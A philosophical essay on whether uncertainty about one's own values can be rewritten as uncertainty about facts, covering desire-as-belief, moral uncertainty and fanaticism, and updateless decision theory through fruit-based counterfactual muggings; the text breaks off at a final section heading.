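*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes each possible world as a pair of a non-evaluative state and an evaluative one, much like the enlarged states (s, θ). If the two parts are independent, learning ordinary facts never changes the probability of a claim about value. The desire-as-belief thesis and invariance can then both hold for ordinary propositions. The friend's remark causes trouble because it is partly about eggs and partly about what is good.

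Bradley and List think we have no reason to insist on invariance when facts and values are correlated. For example, the customer whose baker is good at guessing her taste initially gives a probability of 0.5 to liking carrot cake, and this rises to 0.8 if she learns that it is on sale. It would be strange to require her opinion of carrot cake to stay the same.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey measured the desirability of news relative to what the agent already expects, so news she is certain of has a value of zero. Suppose that dying today would be 100 units worse than surviving. If someone has a 50% chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth 50 and the news that she won't is worth −50. If her chance is 99%, the figures are 1 and −99.

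The gap between living and dying stays at 100, and only the zero point moves. An agent that measures every outcome from a fixed zero, as the enlarged-state formula does, can therefore keep invariance, but it must give up the desire-as-belief thesis.

Lewis's proof holds the proposition "A is good" fixed while the agent's probabilities shift. Hájek and Pettit would keep the thesis but let the proposition change too. On the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, for example, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A, so its content depends on the speaker's state of mind. Lewis thought this solution was too easy, since we can nearly always find some proposition whose probability equals a given degree of desire. Hájek and Pettit reply that we don't have to search for one, because some established ethical theories already provide it. One is the view that the right act is the one with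 the most expected good by the agent's own probabilities. This solution is less attractive to an agent that hopes to learn what is good, because the claim it is investigating may change whenever it gets new evidence.

### How good, and not only whether it is good

The desire-as-belief thesis has a simpler fault, which is that a probability measures how confident we are that something is good and not how good it is. Stefánsson and Bradley give the example of two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall off a boat and may drown. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally so for Bob, and we want both to survive about twice as much as we want either one to. If our desire for something equalled the probability that it is good, the probability that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, but probabilities can't exceed 1. With six friends in the water, the probability that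 saving any particular one would be good could be at most 1/6.

In *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991), John Broome suggested that desires should equal expected goodness instead. As Stefánsson and Bradley write it, the utility of A is

V(A) = Σ g × P(G_g | A),

where G_g is the proposition that the world is good to degree g. If saving both friends makes higher degrees of goodness more likely, it can easily be twice as desirable as saving one. Broome thought that people could accept this whether they believe that goodness depends on our desires or that it doesn't.

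Expected goodness also handles the cake shop better. On the desire-as-belief thesis, the customer should want to degree 0.5 that carrot cake is on sale, because that is the probability that she likes it. But if it is on sale, she will probably like it, so the expected goodness of its being on sale is 0.8. Learning that it is on sale doesn't change this figure, which was already calculated on that assumption.

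Broome's formula is the enlarged-state calculation with the states sorted by how good they are, except that A may be evidence about the state. Lewis's theorem therefore rules out replacing a utility with the probability of a single fixed proposition, but it allows a reduction in which the agent has a utility for every outcome in every enlarged state and is unsure only which state is actual. Broome warned against looking for a fixed proposition, "A is good to degree g", whose probability always equals P(G_g | A). Another of Lewis's theorems, originally about conditional sentences, shows that no such proposition exists.

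None of this settles whether values are facts. The same proof works if we read "good" as "satisfies my desires", so the theorem is as awkward for people who think values are subjective as for those who think them objective.

### Should moral doubt guide action?

An agent can have a consistent set of probabilities for moral theories without being right to act on them. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025), Nicholas Makins uses the name "Analogical View" for the position that rational choice should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts. He illustrates it with a lottery winner who wants to give much of the money away. She gives 40% credence to an impartial theory and 60% to a theory on which she has special duties to her family. The numbers show how "choiceworthy" each option is on each theory:

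| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to her family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

On the Analogical View, she should give to the charity. Some philosophers think she should instead follow the theory she finds most likely, which favours her family. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that she ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of her credences.

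William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the analogy partly on grounds of simplicity. We don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so anyone who wants a separate one for morality should explain why. The analogy also lets us consider the stakes. Most drivers think they probably won't crash but still wear a seatbelt. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable might avoid it because of a small chance that it is seriously wrong, since she would give up only a slightly tastier meal.

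In one sense, an investor ought to buy the shares that will rise, even though she doesn't know which they are, while in another she ought to buy the shares that look best on her evidence. Harman and Weatherson use "ought" in the first sense, which can sound unhelpful because the lottery winner doesn't know which theory is true. The dispute is about whether "ought" also has a sense of the second kind when the doubt is moral.

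One argument against treating values as facts is that mistakes about facts seem to excuse people in a way that moral mistakes don't. We wouldn't blame a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that had passed every test, but we would blame a man who lets a stranger drown because he sincerely believes that strangers don't matter. However, MacAskill and Ord describe the "ought" of moral uncertainty as a rational one, and on that reading the man can be wicked and still have acted rationally, given what he believed. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether this rational "ought" is what a morally anxious person wants to know.

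The objection is weaker for doubts about taste. If a woman isn't sure whether she likes bananas, no one thinks she should ignore her evidence and buy the fruit she would in fact prefer.

### The agent's own wants

Makins accepts the analogy but thinks its defenders overlook the agent's own desires. Decision theory usually advises people on how to achieve their own ends, but all the numbers in the lottery winner's table come from moral theories. The winner might care about her family more than either theory requires, or want to keep some of the money for a house. Makins would therefore ask her how much she wants each option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

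We can add some answers to see how this might change her decision:

| | Supposing the impartial theory | Supposing the family theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a malaria charity | 80 | 45 | 59 |
| Give to her family | 40 | 75 | 61 |

She now gives the money to her family, because she would want to help them a good deal even if the impartial theory were true, and because the charity's advantage under that theory is much smaller than before.

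Makins argues that this change solves three problems. It covers moral codes that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, since a person can still say how much she would want to obey them. It removes the need to compare units across theories, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. And it prevents a theory from dominating her decision merely by assigning enormous values.

Lewis would have answered Makins's question differently. While defending invariance, he imagined that pain was the only good thing and that everyone was about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He gave this possibility almost no credence but valued it highly, because its description included the claim that pain is good. Someone could still answer Makins's question by saying that she would hate everlasting pain even if it were good.

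However, the lottery winner's answers are hard to check because no ordinary choice offers the options she has to compare. She has to compare giving to charity in a world where the impartial theory is true with helping her family in a world where it is false. Each option combines an outcome with a hypothesis, like the prizes in Houlding's impossible gambles.

Her answers also measure how much she cares, which may differ from how much she ought to care. Someone who wouldn't care about animal suffering even if it mattered as much as human suffering could keep eating meat without being irrational by this standard. That is reasonable for a theory about achieving one's ends, but it won't satisfy someone who turned to decision theory because she suspected her ends were wrong.

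### Theories with enormous stakes

If the values do come from moral theories, a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) begins with a milder case, in which someone who has one third of her credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism could avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying.

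| | Kantian ethics (1/3) | Utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

She should tell the truth, and with these values she should do so whenever her credence in Kantian ethics is above 1/111, or about 0.9%. If the Kantian value of lying were −100 million instead of −100, a credence of about one in 100 million would be enough.

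The same thing can happen with doubts about facts. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a mugger promises to create an astronomical amount of value if his victim hands over her wallet. She almost certainly won't get anything, but if the promise is large enough, its expected value is greater than that of keeping the wallet. MacAskill and colleagues therefore suggest that whatever best solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too.

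Baker tests this suggestion on a well-known remedy, setting an upper limit on utility. If nothing could be worth more than 1,000 wallets to the victim, she can keep her wallet whenever she gives the mugger less than one chance in a thousand of telling the truth. She can set this limit because the utility function is her own. But when she is unsure about morality, the values come from the moral theories, and some of these have no upper limit. One version of utilitarianism, for instance, equates an option's value with its expected total wellbeing. Bradley Monton argues against a limit here on the grounds that one more orphan's wellbeing matters just as much however many orphans we have already counted. We could invent a similar theory with a limit, but the agent would then have both theories to consider. As long as she has some credence in the original, its enormous stakes remain in her calculation.

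A defender might argue that no rational person can have an unbounded utility function and that a moral theory is just a claim about which utility function to adopt, so unbounded moral theories should get zero credence. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each extra happy day of life as much as the last, which requires an unbounded function. An agent who isn't certain that this is irrational must give unbounded theories some credence.

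Infinite stakes pose a worse problem. If someone has some credence in a theory that gives an act infinite value and some in a theory that gives it infinitely negative value, the act's expected value is undefined. In some number systems, infinite quantities can be added and subtracted, so the expected value is defined. But a theory with infinite stakes would still outweigh every finite consideration unless the person's credence in it were infinitely small.

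Variance normalisation prevents fanaticism, but Baker objects that it makes the method insensitive to how much is at stake according to each theory. Sensitivity to stakes was one of the main reasons for treating moral doubt like doubt about a car crash.

### One attitude to risk or two?

Another possible remedy for fanaticism is caution about risk. Baker distinguishes maximising expected value from maximising expected utility. Someone who maximises expected dollars must prefer a coin toss for $100 or nothing to a certain $49, but someone who maximises expected utility may take the $49, because each extra dollar can add less to her utility than the one before. The original version of MacAskill and colleagues' method maximises expected value across theories, although they are open to other attitudes to risk.

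If we put facts and values into a single list of enlarged states, the agent has one attitude to risk for both. We can see what this means by comparing two donations, each with an even chance of producing 100 units of value or none. The first depends on a coin toss. The second certainly achieves its aim, but the aim is worth 100 under θ₁ and nothing under θ₂, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. Suppose the agent is cautious, and takes the square root of a value as its utility:

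| | Coin-toss donation | Donation that depends on θ |
|---|---|---|
| Take the square root in every enlarged state, then average | 5 | 5 |
| Average over the coin toss under each hypothesis, take the square root, then average over hypotheses | 7.1 | 5 |

In the first row, the agent is equally cautious about both kinds of doubt and indifferent between the donations. In the second, it is cautious only about moral doubt and prefers the coin toss. No utility function that depends only on the amount of value can reproduce that preference, since the agent faces the same even chance of 100 or 0 with either donation.

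The second calculation is natural if we take values from moral theories, because a theory may assign values to options instead of outcomes. In Baker's example, the utilitarian theory sets an option's value equal to its expected wellbeing, which averages over the results of the coin toss before the agent compares theories. If the agent is risk-neutral throughout, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and both donations are worth 50.

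An agent might seem more cautious about moral doubt than it really is. If it makes 100 donations that depend on separate coin tosses, it can expect a total close to 5,000, whose square root is about 71. If all 100 donations depend on θ₁, the total is either 10,000 or nothing, and the average square root is 50. An agent that judges totals by their square root will therefore prefer the coin tosses, even if it has the same attitude to both kinds of risk, because a mistake about morality would make every donation worthless. This doesn't explain a preference for the coin toss when there is only one donation. The agent might have that preference because it knows the odds of the coin but has little idea what probability to give θ₁.

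### Sweeping the dirt under another part of the carpet

Bradley and Drechsler think the obstacle to a complete reduction is the difficulty of assigning probabilities. They call uncertainty mild if the agent has enough information to make a precise judgement, and severe if the agent can make only a partial or imprecise one. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently give heads a probability of one half, but someone with a coin of unknown bias may reasonably think no particular number is justified.

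Many people treat these cases differently when they bet. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. People may choose this way because they dislike betting when they don't know the odds.

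Bradley and Drechsler's main claim is that we can turn other kinds of uncertainty into uncertainty about facts only by making the factual uncertainty more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

In one of their cases, a walker doesn't know whether her umbrella will keep her dry. She could define a state as one in which she would stay dry if she took the umbrella. Taking it then has a definite result in each state, but she needs probabilities for claims about what would happen if she did things she may never do. Alternatively, she could describe the outcome more vaguely, as "having an umbrella in the rain". She can be sure of getting that outcome, but not of how good it is, because that depends on details such as how cold the rain is. This description turns uncertainty about the outcome into uncertainty about its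 utility, the reverse of Leong's proposal, without giving her any new information.

Road tests can help a car buyer estimate how fast a Porsche is, but she also needs a probability for the claim that speed matters more than safety. Someone deciding whether to help a friend or pursue her own interests likewise needs a probability for the claim that helping is better. No such test bears on either claim. Bradley and Drechsler think our uncertainty about claims like these is normally severe.

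The agent may then have to work with a range of probabilities. In the fruit example, if the agent can say only that the probability of θ₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the apple is worth between 1.2 and 1.8, and the orange is still worth 1.4. An agent that judges each fruit by its lowest value will take the orange, and one that uses the midpoint will take the apple.

A list of value hypotheses may also be incomplete. Bradley and Drechsler consider an agent who suspects she has overlooked something and so adds a state for "any other contingencies". She doesn't know what her acts would lead to in that state, and she has no basis for giving it a probability. A catch-all value hypothesis has the same problems.

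It is less clear that rewriting a doubt about values as a doubt about facts makes it more severe. The car buyer found it just as hard to weigh speed against safety before she described the question as factual. Bradley and Drechsler accept that someone with mild doubts about value can go on maximising expected utility. Someone with severe doubts needs the set of utility functions that Bradley and Drechsler recommend, even if she never rewrites the problem.

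The choice between a set of utility functions and a set of probabilities can still affect what she does. Suppose a woman likes either apples or bananas but has no idea which, and the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She can have a slice of orange worth 0.3, or a lucky dip that is equally likely to give her an apple or a banana. In both calculations, she is cautious and uses the lowest value she can't rule out:

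| | Lucky dip | Slice of orange |
|---|---|---|
| Set of utility functions: find the lowest utility of each fruit, then average over the dip | 0 | 0.3 |
| Set of probabilities for enlarged states: average over the dip and the hypotheses, then find the lowest result | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If she represents her doubt with a set of utility functions, she chooses the orange, because an apple or a banana might be worth nothing. If she uses enlarged states instead, she chooses the lucky dip, because it gives her an even chance of the fruit she likes whichever hypothesis is true. If she could give each hypothesis a single probability of one half, the dip would be worth 0.5 by either method. Rewriting her doubt about values as a doubt about facts therefore preserves her choice when the doubt is mild enough for her to assign such probabilities, but changes it when the doubt is too severe for that.

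## Does the rewriting work under updateless decision theory?

So far, we have assumed that the agent updates, so once it learns which value hypothesis is true, it considers only that case. Leong also asked about updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* The rewriting works under UDT too, but an updateless agent may need the common scale even after learning exactly what it values.

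### Where unknown values enter the formula

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a computer program that receives an input X, containing its memories and everything it has perceived, and must choose an output. The agent has a list of possible worlds, which are also programs, some of which call the agent for a decision. For each output Y, it estimates how all these worlds would run if it answered X with Y, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. The agent doesn't set a world's probability to zero when X shows that it isn't in that world.

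In Wei Dai's version, the programmer writes one utility function into the agent at the start, so the agent is never unsure what it values. The version that cousin_it describes is easier to adapt, because the agent has a utility function for each possible universe, and these functions can differ. We can therefore treat "the agent loves apples" and "the agent loves bananas" as two universes, each with its own utility function.

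*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, then follows the best one. This helps when the best answer in one case depends on the answer in another. Suppose a predictor will reward the agent only if it would say "left" in one case and "right" in the other. An agent that chooses each answer separately has no reason to prefer either word, but an agent that chooses a policy can pick a pair that earns the reward.

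If θ is the only thing the agent is unsure about, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(θ) × k(θ) × u(o(π, θ) | θ),

where o(π, θ) is the outcome of following π if θ is true, and k(θ) is a positive number that puts each utility function on the common scale. This is the enlarged-state formula with policies instead of acts. If the agent will learn θ before it acts, the policy can specify a different act for each hypothesis. The probabilities in the formula stay the same after it learns θ.

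A reader asked cousin_it whether the weights that UDT gives to universes are probabilities or measure how much the agent cares about each universe. cousin_it replied by asking what they would be probabilities of, since a calculation that runs in several universes isn't located in just one of them. The agent can choose a policy without settling this, because it needs only the product P(θ) × k(θ), the same weight we used when we moved stakes into probabilities.

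### When the scale matters

We can work out from the formula when the agent's choice depends on k:

| | Can the scale affect an updating agent's choice? | Can it affect an updateless agent's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts before learning θ | Yes | Yes |
| The agent acts after learning θ, and each case depends only on what it does in that case | No | No |
| The agent acts after learning θ, but its policy also affects the other case | No | Yes |

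Suppose there are two hypotheses, with probabilities p and 1 − p. An agent that acts before learning which is true must do the same thing, a, in both cases. The value of its policy is

p × k₁ × u(a | θ₁) + (1 − p) × k₂ × u(a | θ₂).

The agent has no evidence to update on yet, so it makes the same calculation whether or not it is updateless. In the fruit example, the apple is worse than the orange by 0.4 under θ₁ and better by 0.6 under θ₂. At even odds, the agent should take the apple if k₁/k₂ is below 1.5 and the orange if it is above.

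Now suppose the agent learns θ first, and does a₁ if θ₁ is true and a₂ if θ₂ is true. If neither act affects the other case, the value of its policy is

p × k₁ × u(a₁ | θ₁) + (1 − p) × k₂ × u(a₂ | θ₂).

The agent can choose a₁ to maximise the first term and a₂ to maximise the second. Multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which act maximises it, so the agent can ignore the scale and the probabilities. It takes the orange under θ₁ and the apple under θ₂, as an updating agent would.

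In most ordinary decisions, an updateless agent and an updating agent choose the same option. One of cousin_it's readers objected that a blackjack player doesn't need to think about the cards they drew in other universes. cousin_it agreed that the player's decision has no effect there, so those universes add the same amount to the value of every option. Wei Dai gives an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the actual colour. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been removed. An updating agent would state the same probability.

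The scale drops out only if the agent becomes certain of θ. Suppose that it tastes a slice of apple and has the reaction whose probability was 0.8 under θ₁ and 0.2 under θ₂. If the hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the difference in value between a policy of taking the apple after this reaction and a policy of taking the orange is

0.5 × 0.8 × k₁ × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.2 × k₂ × 0.6 = −0.16k₁ + 0.06k₂.

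It should take the apple only if k₂ is more than about 2.7 times k₁. An updating agent would reach the same conclusion.

Updating and updateless agents can disagree when the agent learns θ for certain but what happens under θ₁ depends on what it would have done under θ₂. An updating agent that has learned θ₂ considers only the results under θ₂, so it can ignore the relative scale k₁/k₂. An updateless agent has to weigh a gain under one hypothesis against a loss under the other, so it needs to know that ratio.

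Someone has to create this connection between the cases, usually by predicting what the agent would do. cousin_it's list of practical applications of UDT included predictors who are sometimes wrong, identical copies of the agent, and people who share its interests.

### A counterfactual mugging over fruit

In the standard counterfactual mugging, the agent gives up $100 after tails because it would have received $10,000 after heads. Both amounts are in dollars, so the agent can compare them directly. We can change the example so that the comparison needs an exchange rate.

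Suppose an agent is equally likely to love only apples or only bananas, and it learns that it loves bananas. Omega, a reliable predictor, asks the agent for one banana and explains that if the agent had loved apples, Omega would have given it ten apples, provided it was the kind of agent that hands over the banana. Let a be the value of an apple to the apple-lover and b the value of a banana to the banana-lover, both on the common scale.

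| | It loves apples (1/2) | It loves bananas (1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if it loves bananas | 10a | −b | 5a − 0.5b |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The updating agent knows it loves bananas, so it compares losing a banana with losing nothing and refuses to give one up. The updateless agent gives up a banana if 5a is greater than 0.5b, that is, if an apple is worth more to the apple-lover than a tenth of what a banana is worth to the banana-lover.

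If a and b are both 1, paying is worth 4.5. But if the agent thinks it loves bananas passionately and would only have been mildly fond of apples, a might be a twentieth of b. Paying is then worth −0.25b, so the agent should refuse. The agent can't learn which of these valuations is right by eating more bananas, because it has to compare a pleasure it has with one it would have had if its tastes were different, as in Houlding's impossible gambles.

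The agent's original probabilities also matter. If it had thought there was only a 1% chance of loving apples, it would give up a banana only if 0.01 × 10a were greater than 0.99b, meaning that an apple would have to be worth more than 9.9 bananas. The agent uses this 1% even though it is now certain that it doesn't love apples.

The agent also has to consider how well Omega predicts. If Omega is right with probability r, an agent that pays gets the apples with probability r in the other case, and one that refuses gets them with probability 1 − r. The agent should therefore pay if 10a × (2r − 1) is greater than b. If Omega is right 60% of the time, the agent should pay only if an apple is worth more than half a banana. If Omega is guessing at random, the agent should always refuse.

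An updating agent would have needed the same exchange rate if Omega had approached it earlier. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing Omega after the coin has landed, although an agent following either would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Similarly, an updating agent that doesn't yet know which fruit it loves might sign a binding contract to hand over the banana. To decide whether to sign, it would have to compare 5a with 0.5b. Once it learns which fruit it loves, it no longer needs the comparison, but an updateless agent still does.

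The agent can't find the exchange rate by applying range normalisation to this choice alone. The two policies differ in value by 10a in one case and b in the other. Range normalisation rescales both differences to 1, so paying gains 1 in one case and loses 1 in the other, and at even odds the agent is indifferent. It would still be indifferent if Omega had offered a million apples. Variance normalisation gives the same result. The agent therefore has to set the scale using a wider range of options, or by some other method.

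### Pretending to have twice as many apples

In Leong's example, the fruit is the same in both cases, and only its value is unknown. Suppose an apple is worth 1 under θ₁ and 2 under θ₂, and the two are equally likely. Omega will give the agent five apples if θ₁ is true, but only if it predicts that the agent would give up three if θ₂ were true. The agent has plenty of apples, and their value doesn't decline as it gets more of them.

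| | Gain under θ₁ | Loss under θ₂ | Expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real apples, worth 1 or 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | −0.5 |
| Payoff rescaling from the prior | 5 pretended apples, worth 5 | 6 pretended apples, worth 6 | −0.5 |
| Apple reset to 1 in each case | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | +1 |

The agent should refuse. Payoff rescaling gives the right answer if the agent applies it to both cases from the start, treating three apples under θ₂ as six apples under θ₁. If the agent instead uses "one apple" as its unit of value under each hypothesis, it accepts the deal, because it would take any offer from Omega over three apples even though only an offer over six is worthwhile.

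Resetting the unit can also make the agent refuse a good deal. Suppose it could give up three apples under θ₁ to gain two under θ₂. The deal is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, so the agent should accept. If the value of an apple is reset to 1, the deal seems to be worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent refuses.

An updating agent that has learned θ₂ is true can safely reset the unit, because it will refuse to give up three apples for nothing whether it counts the loss as 3 or 6. Reading Leong's proposal as something the agent does after discovering how valuable apples are therefore makes it easy to lose track of the original unit. An updateless agent must decide in advance how much an apple will count for under each hypothesis, and keep to those values after it learns which hypothesis is true.

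Moving the stakes into the probabilities works too. The weights become 1/3 and 2/3, and an apple is worth 1 under both hypotheses. Accepting Omega's first offer is then worth 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 3 = −1/3, which is two thirds of −0.5, so the agent again refuses.

If utility is curved, the agent must again rescale totals rather than gains and losses. Suppose it starts with four apples, and x apples are worth √x under θ₁ and 2√x under θ₂. Accepting the first offer would leave it with nine apples under θ₁, raising its utility from 2 to 3, and one apple under θ₂, lowering its utility from 4 to 2. The offer is again worth −0.5. Multiplying the totals under θ₂ by four, as Leong suggested for the square root, turns four apples into 16 and one into four. Their square roots are 4 and 2, so the loss is still 2. If the agent instead quadrupled the three-apple loss, it would have to give up 12 apples when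 it has only four.

The answer to Leong's question about UDT is therefore yes, provided the agent has a common scale, rescales every case from the prior, and doesn't change the scale when it learns θ.

### Adopting whatever values one discovers

Someone might accept UDT for coin tosses but see no reason to make sacrifices for values they turned out not to have. An agent could be updateless about facts only. It would use its original probabilities for everything, including θ, but after learning θ it would judge the outcomes in every case by the utility function it now knows it has.

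This agent pays in the standard counterfactual mugging, because its values are the same after heads and tails. In the fruit version, it refuses because it loves bananas and sees no value in the ten apples it would have received in the other case. If it liked apples a little, it would pay as long as ten apples were worth more to it than one banana. It needs no exchange rate between hypotheses, since it uses only one utility function at a time.

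That is an advantage, but the agent can do badly by every set of values it might have. Suppose that in each case Omega asks for one piece of the agent's favourite fruit. Omega also gives the agent ten pieces of that fruit if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over a piece in the other case.

| | It loves apples | It loves bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in both cases | 9 apples | 9 bananas |
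| Pay only if it loves apples | −1 apple | 10 bananas |
| Pay only if it loves bananas | 10 apples | −1 banana |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Whichever fruit the agent loves, paying in both cases is better than never paying, so the agent can compare these policies without putting apples and bananas on a common scale. But if it loves bananas, it refuses to pay, because paying means giving up a banana and produces only apples in the other case. If it loves apples, it refuses for the same reason, so it never gets any fruit from Omega. This is a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma between the apple-lover and the banana-lover that the agent might have become. Both would do better if both cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

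The agent might escape by noticing that its reasoning would be the same in both cases, with the names of the fruits swapped. In Wei Dai's theory, if two computations always give matching outputs, choosing one output determines the other. The agent would then be choosing between paying in both cases and paying in neither, and it would pay. This doesn't help with Omega's original offer, because only the banana-lover has to give anything up.

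I think this is a serious objection to being updateless about facts only. An agent can justify refusing the original offer by saying that it doesn't know the exchange rate, or that apples don't matter. Neither reason justifies its response to the second offer, where it could have done better by the standards of both the apple-lover and the banana-lover.

An agent could also compromise by giving the apple-lover's apples half as much weight once it learns that it loves bananas. It would then comply with Omega's request in the original fruit mugging only if an apple were worth more than a fifth of a banana, instead of a tenth. If an apple were worth 0.15 bananas, the agent would want to agree beforehand but would refuse when Omega asked. It would also still need an exchange rate between apples and bananas.

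### Values that depend on who one is

Selfishness may be an example of values that change with what the agent observes. Most people seem to care more about themselves than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers how we might design a selfish agent:

- It could care only about its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
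- It could have a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of itself from the start.
- It could start by caring about everyone and then, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

An agent with the last design can't be updateless about facts only, because every observation also changes its values. In the standard counterfactual mugging, seeing the coin land tails makes it stop caring about the person who would have seen heads. It therefore refuses to pay, even though it values money the same way in both cases.

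Wei Dai points out that an agent that cares only about its perceptions also refuses to pay, and that neither agent is "reflectively consistent", meaning that each would want to change how it makes decisions. An agent whose values have changed after each observation would prevent its current values from changing again. A person might instead decide that the changes were mistakes and return to their earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

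The banana-lover could also freeze its values and judge everything by its current utility function from now on, in which case Omega won't get a banana. Or it could rewind them to before it knew what it loved, but then it would again give weight to both utility functions and need an exchange rate between them. Wei Dai doesn't say which is right, and also considers the possibility that people value keeping their inconsistent way of making decisions.

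The discussion of the post contains a simpler example. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the choosing copy to give two units to the other, since either copy could turn out to be "me". After the copying, the choosing copy will take one unit for itself. For an egoist, not knowing which copy one will be includes not knowing whose pleasure matters, though it sounds like uncertainty about a fact. The common scale is easy to find here because the copies are identical. It would be harder if the copying also changed their tastes.

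One commenter objected that selfishness doesn't require values that change. An agent can have the fixed goal of helping a particular person, including the versions of that person in other possible cases. It can pick out that person by pointing to itself, without a detailed description. The commenter compared this to a memory address, which finds the right data only in the same computer. I think this works for the coin toss, because the people who might see heads or tails are versions of the same person, so a selfish agent could pay Omega. It is less clear how to treat the copies, because an agent that pointed to itself before the copying would have pointed to someone who becomes two people.

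### Does an updateless agent need expected utility?

The formula for V(π) adds up the value of what happens under each hypothesis. Wei Dai's original theory is more general because it allows the agent to have a utility function over complete lists of histories, with one history for each possible world. We can split this function into a probability and a utility for each world only if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others.

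This condition can fail. Suppose an agent doesn't know what it will turn out to value, but wants to be equally generous whatever that is. Then it prefers to give to charity under θ₂ if it also gives under θ₁, and prefers not to give under θ₂ if it doesn't give under θ₁. If the outcome in each case depends only on what the agent does in that case, the formula would have to make giving under θ₂ both better and worse than not giving, which is impossible for any choice of probabilities, utilities and scale. A utility function over complete lists can represent these preferences because it can rank the four policies directly.

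We could restore the formula by including what the agent would have done under the other hypothesis as part of the outcome. Giving would then be one outcome if the agent would also have given under the other hypothesis, and a different outcome if it wouldn't have. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects to this kind of repair because it can make any choices fit expected utility theory, so the theory no longer rules anything out.

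The essay is about the independence axiom, a standard axiom of rational preference. It requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy this axiom if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible. The second condition is called consequentialism in this context. An updateless agent doesn't meet it, because it hands over a banana for the sake of apples that it can no longer receive.

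In a 2022 comment that the essay quotes, Scott Garrabrant went further and concluded that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that agents stop caring about the possible worlds in which an observation went differently. Updateless agents still care about those worlds. His argument also weakens the case for adding up utilities across value hypotheses, because Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum only if the agent's overall preferences satisfy the usual axioms, including independence.

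However, an updateless agent that ranks policies by V(π) can satisfy independence if we apply the axiom to the full set of results that each policy might have. In the fruit mugging, the agent prefers keeping a banana to losing one but chooses the policy on which it loses one. This doesn't violate independence, because the two policies don't share the same C. In the other case, the policy of paying yields ten apples and the policy of refusing yields none.

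Commenters on the essay pointed out that an agent that satisfies independence can also stick to its plans, so sticking to its plans gives an agent no reason to drop the axiom. Hammond's argument doesn't show that an updateless agent must maximise expected utility, but it also gives the agent no reason to do anything else.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai explained that UDT came partly from asking what would happen without the axiom. A 2009 post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, had already suggested that the axiom doesn't make sense when an agent is unsure who or where it is. The example of the copies shows why. If a coin toss decides whether someone gets an apple or nothing, only one of these happens. But if one copy gets an apple and the other gets nothing, both happen, and it seems reasonable to care about the inequality between the copies.

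Wei Dai nevertheless used expected utility in the original formula to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what a complicated program will do. The post called this "a temporary placeholder" until someone found the right method. In 2026, Wei Dai wrote that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open.

If an updateless agent's preferences don't split into a value for each case, it can still choose the policy it ranks highest, but Leong's method of rescaling payoffs one case at a time no longer works. For the agent that wants to be equally generous whatever it values, the number of pretended apples a gift under θ₂ is worth depends on whether the agent would also have given under θ₁.

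## Should an agent still act for values it has learned it does not hold?

An updateless agent that loves bananas may give one up for the sake of apples it would have enjoyed had its tastes been different. To decide whether it should, it needs an exchange rate between the two fruits, which it may not have. An exchange rate seems unnecessary when two value hypotheses both favoured a bargain beforehand. The agent may then have a reason to keep the bargain even after learning that one of the hypotheses is false.

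### A bargain about the size of the universe

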